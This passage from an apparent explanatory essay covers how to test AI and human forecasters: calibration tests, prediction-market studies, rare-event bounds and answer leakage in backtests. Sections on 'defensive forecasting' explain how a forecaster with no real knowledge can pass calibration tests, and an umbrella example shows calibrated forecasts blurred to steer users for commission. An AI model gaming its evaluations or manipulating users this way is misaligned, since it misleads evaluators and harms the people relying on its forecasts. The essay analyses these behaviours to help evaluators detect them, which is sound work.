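The evaluator has to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes. With twelve unrelated subjects and a 5% test on each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster fails at least one test 46% of the time, so someone who searches afterwards will often find a "weak subject" even when there is none. The outcome can also influence the labels. If a language model sorts questions by subject after they resolve, it may label a border dispute "war" because war broke out.

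The groups must also be few enough for the data. Ten yes/no features, such as "about Asia" or "open for more than a month", define 1,024 combinations. The 1,265 questions in Turtel and colleagues' test would average about one per combination, which is too few to measure a frequency.

Even twelve subjects are a lot for a record of that size, because each would get only about 105 questions. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 17 percentage points for the average gap in every subject at once. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 1,235 questions per subject, or 14,800 in all. Errors within a subject can still cancel out in the average, so an evaluator may want to check ten bands of forecasts in each. For the same margin, those 120 cells require about 203,000 questions, if the questions are independent and evenly spread.

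### A million human forecasts

Human forecasters and markets have produced records of this size. In October 2026, PNAS published a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, who examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years, twelve subjects, and horizons from hours to years. According to a summary quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time, but a finer analysis found systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those in elections.

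A million forecasts spread evenly over twelve subjects would give a margin of about 0.6 points for each subject's average gap and 2.2 points for each of the 120 cells. The true margins are wider because many contracts depend on the same election or war. A study of this size can still detect errors of a few points by subject, but a record of a thousand questions is too small to detect most of them.

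Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, gives sizes for six subjects on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. For each subject and each span of time before resolution, Le fits the equation

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a=0$, a slope $b$ of 1 means prices match frequencies. A higher slope means prices are too close to 50%, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. For each of Le's slopes, the table gives the frequency that a price of 70 cents would imply if $a$ were zero.

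| Subject | Markets | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6,609 | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 55,637 | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 76,181 | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Finance | 38,058 | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| Weather | 26,911 | 64% | 68% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 7,212 | 67% | 68% | 69% |

Le's political result concerns a different error from the one in the PNAS study. Prices are too close to 50%, which makes them too low for favourites and too high for long shots. These errors can cancel in the average for politics, so an evaluator who checks only whether political events happen more often than forecast could miss them.

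The political figures are also less certain than the number of trades suggests. Le fits the equation to individual trades, 4.9 million of them in politics, but all trades in a market share one outcome. There are at most 6,609 political outcomes, and many of those markets concern the same elections. On Polymarket, with 14,225 political markets, Le finds the same kind of error, but smaller. The average slope is 1.31, compared with 1.64 on Kalshi, so a price of 70 cents would mean a probability of about 75% instead of 80%. This supports the Kalshi result, though both exchanges took bets on the same big events, such as the 2024 US presidential election.

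Finer groups give less reliable results. Le divides the Kalshi trades into 216 cells by subject, time and trade size. In politics, the slope was 0.53 higher for large trades than for single-contract trades (95% interval 0.29 to 0.75). On Polymarket the difference was 0.11, and its interval included zero. A weakness that an AI developer finds in one narrow group may likewise not reappear on another platform.

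Good overall results also do not guarantee useful forecasts on a particular subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) point out in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that people who bet on epidemics are self-selected and typically have no training in epidemiology.

### How a bet uses a feature

A gambler who uses the same stake $\lambda$ for all 200 questions in the opening example cannot make money, because the two errors cancel. To profit, the gambler has to vary the stake by subject.

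Antonov and colleagues construct such bets for quantile forecasts, and the same construction works for yes/no questions. Before each outcome, the gambler writes down a list of numbers $\phi_t$ that describe the question, and sets

$$\lambda_t = \theta_t \cdot \phi_t,$$

a weighted sum with weights $\theta_t$ learned from earlier outcomes. A limit on the weights ensures that no bet can lose more than half the wealth.

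In the example, one feature is enough. Let $\phi_t$ be 1 for politics and −1 for the economy. A weight of 0.476 then backs 80% on every political question and 60% on every economic one. On this record it turns 1 into about 125, well above the threshold of 20. The political questions alone would have yielded only 13 and the economic ones 9.6, so neither subject alone provides enough evidence. (A gambler who had to learn the weight would earn less.)

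Antonov and colleagues compare auditors with three levels of information. A marginal auditor knows only past hits and misses, where a hit is an outcome at or below the forecast quantile. A single-feature auditor also knows one feature of each case, such as whether a store is running a promotion, and a full-feature auditor knows all the listed features. An auditor who rejects calibration for one feature has also refuted the full-feature claim and knows where to look for the fault.

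One of their simulations shows how much a marginal auditor can miss. Hits occurred with the right overall frequency, but the chance of each hit depended on whether the previous outcome had been a hit. A gambler who always bet in the same direction usually failed to reject calibration within 1,460 rounds, or rejected it only near the end. A gambler who took the previous outcome into account rejected it quickly across much of the range of settings.

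A check for false alarms used 1,000 simulated series of daily sales over 1,460 days, with forecasts that were correct by construction. The rejection rates stayed close to the permitted 5%. When Chronos-2 forecast 500 of the same series, the strongest evidence of miscalibration came from promotions and prices. For the 1,115 Rossmann stores, it came from promotions and Saturdays.

Adding features did not always help, since a gambler with only the most informative feature may reject sooner than one who has to learn weights for all of them. The bets are also linear in the features, so the evaluator has to anticipate some combinations of features. Suppose forecasts are too high for short political and long economic questions, and too low by the same amount for long political and short economic ones. If all four kinds are equally common, the gambler cannot detect these errors using separate features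 for subject and length, and the evaluator has to add their product as another feature.

### Averaging over many groups

The evaluator can have a separate gambler bet against the forecasts in each group, instead of using one gambler with many features. The evaluator divides the starting money among the gamblers and adds up their wealth, so the total is the average of their e-values. If every forecast is right given what was known, no gambler has an expected gain, so their combined wealth has none either. This holds even if the groups overlap and the gamblers win and lose together.

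Antonov and colleagues' version, the "grand specialists", can detect errors faster than the full-feature gambler when there are many features, because each specialist has only one thing to learn.

Splitting the money among gamblers means each needs a larger gain to reach the same total, just as when one gambler splits the money among rival forecasts. If there are twelve equal shares and only one gambler makes a profit, that gambler must multiply their share by 240 to bring the total to 20. The next table again uses forecasts of 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. It assumes that only one group has this error, that its gambler bets using the true rate, and that the other gamblers end with nothing.

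| Number of groups | Questions needed in the faulty group | Total questions if groups are equal and separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 106 |
| 12 | 195 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 270 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 352 | 352,000 |

Going from one group to a thousand only slightly more than triples the number of questions needed in the faulty group. The total number of questions grows much more because each group receives only a small part of the record. If some subjects matter more than others, the evaluator can give their gamblers more money at the start. A gambler who starts with half the total needs to multiply that money by only 40.

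A total wealth of 20 shows that at least one group is miscalibrated, but not which one. To limit the chance of wrongly naming any group to 5%, the evaluator can name only those whose gamblers have multiplied their share by at least 240. Antonov and colleagues also suggest a less strict procedure, published by Wang and Ramdas in 2022, which limits the expected proportion of named groups that are named wrongly. With twelve groups and a limit of 5%, the evaluator may name three if each of their gamblers has multiplied its share by at least 80. For this procedure, the evaluator must read every gambler's wealth at the same moment instead of stopping each at its own peak.

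### Rare events

A general calibration score shows almost nothing about how well a forecaster is calibrated on events it gives a 1% chance. If those events happen 5% of the time, the gap is only four percentage points, so the forecaster's expected calibration error can still be below 0.05. Le's analysis leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so it does not cover this range.

Suppose that none of $n$ independent events happens. If each had the chance $\pi$, the probability of this would be $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

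$$\pi \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of the events in 300 questions happened, the data support the claim that the chance was at most about 1% per question. If the chances differ between questions, the bound applies to their average, so a few of the events may have been much more likely.

Under this bound, 149 questions with no events are enough to certify a rate of at most 2%. But if the true rate is 1%, 78% of sets of 149 questions will include at least one event. At that true rate, an evaluator who allows for a few events needs about 460 questions for an even chance of certifying the forecaster, and nearly 1,000 for an 80% chance.

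To refute a forecast of 1%, the gambler bets on a higher or lower rate. When the true rate is 2% and the gambler backs it, the expected log growth is only about 0.0039 per question, so reaching 20 takes about 765 questions. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Stated chance | True chance | Questions to reach 20 | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 765 | 15 |
| 1% | 10% | 21 | 2 |
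| 0.1% | 0.2% | 7,700 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 213 | 2 |
| 1% | 0% | 298 | 0 |

When the true chance is twice the stated one, an evaluator needs to see about fifteen events to detect the error, however rare the events are. About two are enough to detect a tenfold error. With a few hundred questions, an evaluator can therefore discover that a system's "1 in 1,000" is really 1 in 100, but cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500.

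Testing rare events within each subject requires even more questions. If a test splits its starting money equally among twelve subjects, it takes about 1,400 questions in one subject to detect that events forecast at 1% happen 2% of the time there. That means nearly 17,000 questions in total if all subjects have the same number.

### One-off disasters

Suppose a system gives a 1% chance that a particular virus causes a pandemic this year. If no pandemic occurs, the formula with $n=1$ gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that there would have been one. A gambler who bet against the pandemic at those odds could have earned at most 1%.

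If the pandemic happens after a forecast of 1%, a gambler who bet as if the chance were 20% has multiplied their wealth by 20. That is enough to refute the forecast at the 5% level, provided that the evaluator chose this question and this bet in advance. Picking the question afterwards from a hundred forecasts of 1% would prove nothing, since a calibrated forecaster should expect one such surprise on average. Even if the true chance was 20%, the bet would refute the forecast only one time in five.

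An evaluator therefore cannot certify a forecast of a single disaster from any record without relating it to other forecasts. One way is to pool it with many others of the same kind, such as forecasts of pandemics from other viruses, bank failures and dam collapses. This assumes that the forecaster's error is similar throughout the pool. If 764 events have a true chance of 1% and one has a chance of 50%, the average is only 0.06 percentage points above 1%, far too small a difference to notice.

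Pooling also needs enough independent outcomes. Suppose 300 questions consist of 30 clusters of ten, and all the events in a cluster happen together or not at all. If no event happens, the upper bound is 9.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 questions were independent. Bank failures in one financial crisis are almost this closely linked. The record may also contain no crisis, and then hundreds of outcomes from calm periods provide little evidence about the forecasts that matter most.

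An alternative is to test forecasts of the steps that lead to a disaster. A forecast of 0.1% might be the product of three probabilities of 10% each: that the virus spreads between people, that it reaches several continents, and that it kills more than a million. Distinguishing 20% from a stated 10% takes only about 67 questions, so each step looks much easier to test than the 0.1% forecast.

The last step, however, can be tested only when the first two have happened. If their stated chances are right, that is one case in a hundred, so 67 tests of the last step require about 6,700 viruses. Testing the 0.1% forecast directly takes 7,700. Splitting the forecast into steps saves a lot of data only if the evaluator can borrow cases from elsewhere, such as outbreaks of other diseases, and assume that the system makes the same errors there. It also relies on conditional forecasts, which are forecasts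 of one event assuming that another happens. Whether AI can make them is the first open problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

Evaluators can also test forecasters on earlier and more common events in the same field. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that it examines, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Evaluators can use this result to judge the forecasts of catastrophe only if they assume that skill over three years carries over to much longer periods and much rarer events.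 Even then, the result gives no reason to trust one group more than the other on catastrophe.

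## "It passed the calibration test, so it knows something"

A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 16% of the events in some category happen, a forecaster who gives 16% every time passes any test that compares stated probabilities with frequencies. This forecaster needs to know only the base rate, the share of such events that happen.

A forecaster can pass a test that compares only averages without even knowing the base rate. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives 0% on the first question and then repeats the last outcome, giving 100% if the event happened and 0% if it did not. After $T$ questions, the forecasts add up to the number of events among the first $T-1$, so the average forecast is within $1/T$ of the share of events, whatever happens. If the outcomes alternate 1, 0,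 1, 0, every forecast is completely certain and wrong.

An evaluator who checks each stated probability separately will notice that none of the "100%" events happened. But a forecaster with no knowledge can pass this stricter test too.

### Calibrated whatever happens

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. They had written up the result in 1991, but Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals kept rejecting it on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

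Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes and sees all past forecasts but not the next one. The forecaster picks each forecast from $N$ evenly spaced values, and the loss is the observed calibration error, averaged over those values as in the ECE.

Suppose first that the opponent has to reveal their strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the probability of each event and state it, rounded to the nearest of the $N$ values. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the error. Chance adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average after $T$ questions. When $T = N^3$, this is also $1/(2N)$, so the expected error is at most $1/N$.

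A real opponent doesn't reveal its strategy, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem the forecaster doesn't need to know it. In a game with finitely many moves where both players may randomize, if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, it also has one randomized strategy that is good against all of them. Hart points out that this kind of inference usually fails. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children.

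With 20 values, a forecaster who knows nothing has an expected error of at most 0.05 after 8,000 questions. With 33 values and about 36,000 questions, the expected error plus the 95% margin is low enough to certify an ECE below 0.05. The certificate would be correct, because this forecaster is calibrated, but it would not show that the forecaster knows anything.

### Any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes

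Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that cleverer tests have the same weakness as calibration. His result covers every test that takes $n$ forecasts and their outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. If a forecaster who states the right conditional probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the outcomes, then some randomized forecasting method that needs no knowledge of the process also passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence of outcomes.

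The argument uses the same game, except that the forecaster now wins by passing the test. If the forecaster knows the opponent's process, it can state the true probabilities and win at least 95% of the time, because the test is guaranteed to pass a forecaster who does so at least that often. The same holds if the opponent draws the process at random from a known distribution, since a random choice among processes is itself a process with its own conditional probabilities. A version of the minimax theorem for infinitely many strategies then gives the forecaster a single randomized strategy that works against every process.

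The proof assumes only that the test rarely rejects honest forecasters. Making those rejections rarer also makes the test easier for an ignorant forecaster to pass. If the test wrongly rejects the truth only 1% of the time, the ignorant forecaster passes 99% of the time. A longer record doesn't help, because the theorem holds for every $n$. Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that requires an infinite record of forecasts and outcomes.

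A failed test is still as much evidence of miscalibration as before. The strategy for passing without knowledge can also be hard to compute. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes may encode a large number in binary, followed by its factors. Forecasters fail if the list of factors is correct and they gave it a low probability. Passing without knowledge then requires factoring large numbers, and no efficient method for doing that is publicly known.

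### Answering a known bet

Calibration tests are much easier to pass. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, give a simple strategy against the betting test. Let $S(p)$ be the gambler's stake if the forecast is $p$, positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. The gambler's wealth changes by

$$S(p)\,(y-p).$$

Suppose the forecaster knows the function $S$ before giving the forecast, and $S$ is continuous. The forecaster then does the following:

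- If $S(p)=0$ for some $p$, state that $p$. The gambler stakes nothing.
- If $S$ is always positive, state 100%. Then $y-p$ is 0 or −1, so the gambler cannot gain.
- If $S$ is always negative, state 0%. Then $y-p$ is 0 or 1, and again the gambler cannot gain.

There is no other case, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. The gambler's wealth never rises, whatever the outcomes.

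If the gambler has a probability of their own in mind, this strategy amounts to copying it, since nobody bets against their own forecast. The gambler who bets as if the true probability were half the stated one always bets against the event, so the forecaster's best defence is to state 0% every time. That gambler turned a stake of 1 into about 200 on the withdrawn World Monitor table. Against 32 forecasts of 0%, the same gambler would have lost half their wealth on each of the five events that happened and ended with about 0.03, so a forecaster who called all five events impossible would have passed the test.

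A gambler betting the other way would have refuted those forecasts at the first event, so a sensible evaluator employs both. But the sum of their stakes is again a function of $p$, and if it is continuous the forecaster can answer it in the same way. Vovk and colleagues combine gamblers who watch every part of the scale and arrive at

$$S(p) = \sum_{i} e^{-(p-p_i)^2/4\sigma^2}\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where $i$ runs over the past questions. This is the sum of past errors, counting mainly those of forecasts close to $p$. If forecasts near 50% have been too low and forecasts near 70% too high, the forecaster looks between them for a value where the errors cancel. A computer finds it to within a thousandth by halving the interval ten times.

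Vovk and colleagues tried this with $\sigma = 0.01$ on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the tosses, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running share of ones. They fell fairly quickly once the zeros began and rose again during the ones, though they lingered around 50% on the way up. The program has no model of what it is forecasting and only corrects its own past errors.

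A gambler can escape this defence with a stake that jumps, for example by betting 1 on the event if the forecast is below 50% and 1 against it otherwise. No forecast makes that stake zero. The forecaster then has to randomize, giving $p_1$ just below 50% or $p_2 = 50\%$ with equal probability. Whatever the outcome, the gambler's expected gain is

$$\tfrac12(y-p_1) - \tfrac12(y-p_2) = \tfrac12(p_2-p_1),$$

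which is negligible if the two values are close enough. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the general randomized strategy by smoothing the gambler's stakes, and shows that for yes/no questions the forecaster never has to choose between more than two values.

The trick fails if the forecaster has to stay on a fixed grid, because the two values cannot move closer together. V'yugin proved that a gambler's wealth can then grow without limit if the outcomes are suitably chosen. If forecasts are multiples of 5%, the gambler in this example gains an average of 0.025 per unit staked. By staking about a tenth of their wealth each time, they would reach 20 times their starting wealth after roughly 2,400 questions. With whole percentages, it would take about 60,000 questions.

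### Whether an AI forecaster could do this

An AI system could use these strategies only if it or its developer knew which test the evaluator would use, or at least how likely the evaluator was to choose each test. This condition is easy to meet because the usual calibration measures are public.

The system would also have to learn each outcome and adjust before the next forecast. A language model that stays fixed after training and never sees its own results cannot do this. If such a model is calibrated on new questions, its calibration did not come from correcting its errors on them, though it may have learned little more than the base rate for each type of question. A developer can supply feedback by repeatedly adjusting the system on resolved questions, but feedback on one-year questions arrives a year after the forecast, and the guarantees above do not cover such delays.

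Finally, the strategies need either a test without jumps or a forecaster that chooses at random between particular values it calculates from the record. Language models often give slightly different probabilities when asked twice, but that variation isn't enough.

A developer is more likely to add a correction step. Foster and Hart analyze a simple one, which replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when the system gave that forecast before. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the amount miscalibration had added, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

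Suppose a system gives 30%, 60% or 90% at random, and 16% of the events happen. After enough questions, the correction step turns all three values into about 16%. The published forecasts are then nearly calibrated, although the system's original forecasts contain no information about which events will happen. Suppose a second system gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time and 30% to events that happen 5% of the time. Its corrected forecasts of 60% and 5% are far more useful, but an evaluator who looks only at calibration cannot tell the two systems apart, because their published forecasts are equally well calibrated.

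### Hiding the test

An evaluator could keep the bets secret, but Foster and Vohra argue that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a lottery over known tests. If each of those tests rarely rejects the truth, so does the lottery, and Sandroni's argument applies to it. This requires the forecaster to know the lottery's odds. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that a forecaster can prepare for any one test of this kind but not for all of them at once. An evaluator whose choice the forecaster cannot predict therefore has an advantage. The evaluator can also keep designing new bets on future forecasts without affecting the 5% error guarantee.

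A calibration test can be informative even if the forecaster knows the bets in advance, as long as there are enough of them. If a gambler bets separately on politics and economics, the forecaster has to match the frequency of events in each to avoid losing. Perdomo and Recht show that a defensive forecaster can do this for many features at once. Its forecasts then reflect real patterns in the outcomes, even if it found them only by correcting errors. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the forecasts capture the patterns the bets could have exploited, but it isn't evidence about other patterns.

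### Asking for a complete theory

Another solution is to ask for more than forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that a test must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed to prevent ignorant forecasters from passing. Their nonmanipulable test therefore requires an expert to submit a complete theory before the first outcome, with a probability for the next event after every possible history. For 20 yes/no questions, that means 1,048,575 probabilities.

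In a simplified version, the tester lists infinitely many sequences in advance, such as all those with only finitely many events. For each one, the tester finds an opening stretch long enough that the theory gives a small enough probability to outcomes that match the stretch but later depart from the sequence. The limit is 1/64 for the first sequence, 1/128 for the second, and so on. The theory fails if the actual outcomes match the opening stretch of any listed sequence and later depart from that sequence. A correct theory fails with probability at most 1/32, the sum of these limits.

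Even if an ignorant expert picks a theory at random, some sequences of outcomes would lead the test to reject almost any theory the expert might pick, because a long enough sequence is improbable enough under nearly all of them.

The weakness is in the words "long enough". Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) that for any number of outcomes fixed in advance, an ignorant expert can choose a lottery that survives that long with high probability. This holds for every test that rarely rejects the truth, including their own. So even when experts supply a complete theory, a finite record cannot expose every ignorant one unless the tester rules out some possible processes beforehand.

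The demand is less absurd for an AI forecaster than for a person, because an evaluator can run a fixed program on invented histories and record its forecasts. If the system searches the web, the evaluator would also need to invent news to match each history.

### Beating the base rate

Scores that reward information are more practical. Let $\bar y(p)$ be the share of events that happened among those forecast at $p$. The Brier score is then the sum of two averages over the record:

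$$\text{average of } (y-\bar y(p))^2 \;+\; \text{average of } (\bar y(p)-p)^2.$$

The second average measures miscalibration, and a forecaster can make it small without knowing anything. The first, which Foster and Hart call the refinement score, is low only if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters A (always 50%) and B (90% or 10%) both have zero miscalibration, so their Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.09 equal their refinement scores. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score.

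A Brier score has no natural pass mark, so the evaluator needs a benchmark. A score of 0.09 is excellent for close elections and poor for questions with obvious answers. Foster and Vohra point out that such scores can rank two forecasters but cannot validate one of them against an unknown process.

Narrowly beating a benchmark doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) considers a test that a forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a known rival gave it. An ignorant forecaster can pass by picking one possible sequence at random, giving it zero probability, and raising the rival's probabilities for all the others in proportion. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sequences, so this works at least 99.9% of the time.

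The improvement is tiny, though, only a factor of 1024/1023 if the rival gives 50% throughout. The evaluator can close this loophole by requiring a factor of 20. This is the betting test with the roles reversed. The forecaster is now the gambler, betting at the benchmark's odds, and if those odds are right, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that factor.

With a benchmark of 50%, forecaster B multiplies the wealth by 1.8 after a good forecast and by 0.2 after a bad one, and needs about eight questions to reach the test's threshold. A forecaster who can only separate events with a 60% chance from those with a 40% chance needs about 149. Forecaster A never reaches the threshold, however many questions it answers.

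Sandroni's theorem does not apply here because this test fails some honest forecasters. If every event has a 50% chance, an expert who knows that and says so will never beat the benchmark. Pomatto proves that evaluators can tell informed forecasters from ignorant ones in finite time only if they restrict the processes they consider possible. The best test then compares the forecaster, as this one does, with an imaginary forecaster who starts with little information about which of those processes is the right one.

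The benchmark must be fair. If only 16% of events happen, anyone who always forecasts that base rate will beat a benchmark that always forecasts 50%. A forecaster who beats the true base rate knows something, but perhaps only that incumbents usually win, or the odds on a betting market.

Comparing two forecasters directly can reveal more. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true process, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed number of outcomes. Foster and Vohra describe a related test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each probability the other gives. For example, if forecaster A says 50% when forecaster B says 90%, and those events happen 90% of the time, A fails. But if neither expert knows the process, both can produce forecasts that pass a comparison, even without coordinating.

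### Calibrated forecasts that steer the user

A forecaster who does know something can also hide it and stay calibrated. Jain and Perchet imagine a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60% and 40% is calibrated too. In their ten-day example, both pass a test that allows an average error of 0.1, while a forecaster who says 100% and 0% fails.

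Now suppose the forecaster earns a commission on umbrellas, and users buy one for the day whenever the forecast is at least 60%, the point at which it becomes worth the price. Over 100 typical days, half of them following rain, the forecaster could do this:

| Yesterday | Days | True chance of rain | Honest forecast | Steering forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Dry | 25 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
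| Dry | 25 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The steering forecast is 60% on 75 days, and it rains on 45 of them. It is 20% on 25 days, and it rains on 5 of them. The forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated, but users now buy 75 umbrellas instead of 50. If an umbrella costs 0.6 and is worth 1 when it rains, their total gain falls from 10 to zero.

Jain and Perchet prove that, when the penalty for failing the test is large enough, a forecaster who knows the process can do no better in the long run than to merge true probabilities and publish their average. The forecaster is free to choose which ones to merge. A forecaster who doesn't know the process can also be calibrated, but is generally less able to influence the people who use the forecasts. Jain and Perchet apply the model to a financial platform that wants its users to spend more time on it, and find that vague forecasts can serve the platform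 better than truthful ones.

In the umbrella example, steering raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.22, but an evaluator would see a problem only if they knew that 0.16 was possible. A gambler can detect the problem more easily by looking at yesterday's weather, because the "60%" days are rainy 80% of the time after rain and 20% of the time after a dry day. A gambler who bet on those rates would typically reach a wealth of 20 in a little over three weeks.

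## "It was calibrated on past questions"

Live forecasts take months or years to resolve, so developers usually test a forecaster on questions that have already resolved. In this kind of test, called a backtest, the system answers as if it were some earlier date, and the developer can score its answers the same day.

Let $\eta_{\text{past}}(v)$ be the true frequency of events that the system forecasts at $v$ in the backtest, and $\eta_{\text{live}}(v)$ the frequency among the forecasts that users will buy. Users need $\eta_{\text{live}}$, but a backtest measures $\eta_{\text{past}}$. The two agree if the system did not already know the answers to the backtest questions, the deployed system is the same as the tested one, and users ask the same kind of questions. A larger backtest narrows the margin of error around $\eta_{\text{past}}$ but does not bring $\eta_{\text{past}}$ closer to $\eta_{\text{live}}$.

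### Answers in the training data

Developers try to use only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. These dates are imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of GPT-4o whose official cutoff was October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, the model answered that there was no record of a meeting. When its instructions gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

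Evaluators can easily misjudge which outcomes a model could already know. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* treats the outcomes of markets that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward as unknown to all four of its Claude models, but it lists later cutoffs for three of them, one as late as January 2026.

A question can also leak if it resolves after a model's training cutoff but the forecast is dated before the cutoff. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest cutoff among the models. Each model forecast every market as of five dates, from just after it opened to just before it closed, and the typical market was open for about three months. On the early dates, a model with a late cutoff could have been trained on news that traders did not have yet. With web search, four models beat the market price on the first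 date and none did on the last, but some of that early lead may come from later news.

### Search results from the future

When a forecaster searches the web during a backtest, developers rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They collected about 100 pages per question with Google's filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model check each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page stated the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

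Some pages had been updated since publication. One search about North Korean missile tests returned a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking its printed date would not have caught the later update.

On 93 questions whose answers the search had revealed, a model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about as bad as answering 50% every time. It scored 0.108 with the pages that leaked strong hints or answers.

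Even with a perfect date filter, search results can reflect later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently.

### How two developers measured their leaks

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research a question separately and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. A language model checked 4,411 search responses for leaks and flagged 236. The researchers then checked 502 responses by hand, finding 16 real leaks among 81 flagged responses and 9 among 421 unflagged ones. They estimated that 1.65% of all responses leaked.

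That estimate is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of all responses, so the sample overstates how many leaks the model catches. Weighting the two groups by their actual sizes gives

$$\frac{236\times\frac{16}{81} + 4175\times\frac{9}{421}}{4411} \approx 3.1\%.$$

Removing everything the model flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring, but by the same weighting the model flagged only about a third of the leaks.

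The leak rate also depends on the model that writes the queries. In Alur and colleagues' system, gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat every other model they tried, but they then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents a forecaster called BLF with four layers of protection against leaks: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that discards results containing later news, date limits on data tools, and a block on pages that might contain the answer. A second language model audited 2,272 search results and found 341 leaks, 320 of which had been removed before BLF saw them. The other 21 were 1.5% of the 1,375 results that BLF saw.

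This is a share of search results, not of questions. The audited set had 200 questions, so the 21 leaks could have affected up to about a tenth of them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate, 137 leaks in 10,000 filtered results. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the other results, so by the $3/n$ rule the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 1.7%.

To see what leaks do to calibration, suppose that events forecast at 80% really happen 70% of the time, and that a share $\ell$ of the forecasts at 80% rest on a leaked answer and always come true. The backtest then shows a frequency of

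$$0.7 + 0.3\,\ell.$$

If a tenth of these forecasts leaked, the frequency is 73%, and most of the overconfidence is still visible. If a third leaked, the frequency is 80%, and the system looks perfectly calibrated.

BLF's filter also discarded 577 harmless results, 30% of the harmless total. A deployed system without this filter would see more evidence than the tested one, so the two are not quite the same. Paleka and colleagues add that discarding an updated page also hides what it said before the update. If the old version pointed to the wrong outcome, the filter makes the question easier than it was at the time.

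### Adjusting the probabilities afterwards

Both systems include a final correction called Platt scaling, which stretches or shifts the forecasts on the scale of log odds. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much toward 50%, and therefore replace each forecast $p$ with $p'$, where

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt3\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

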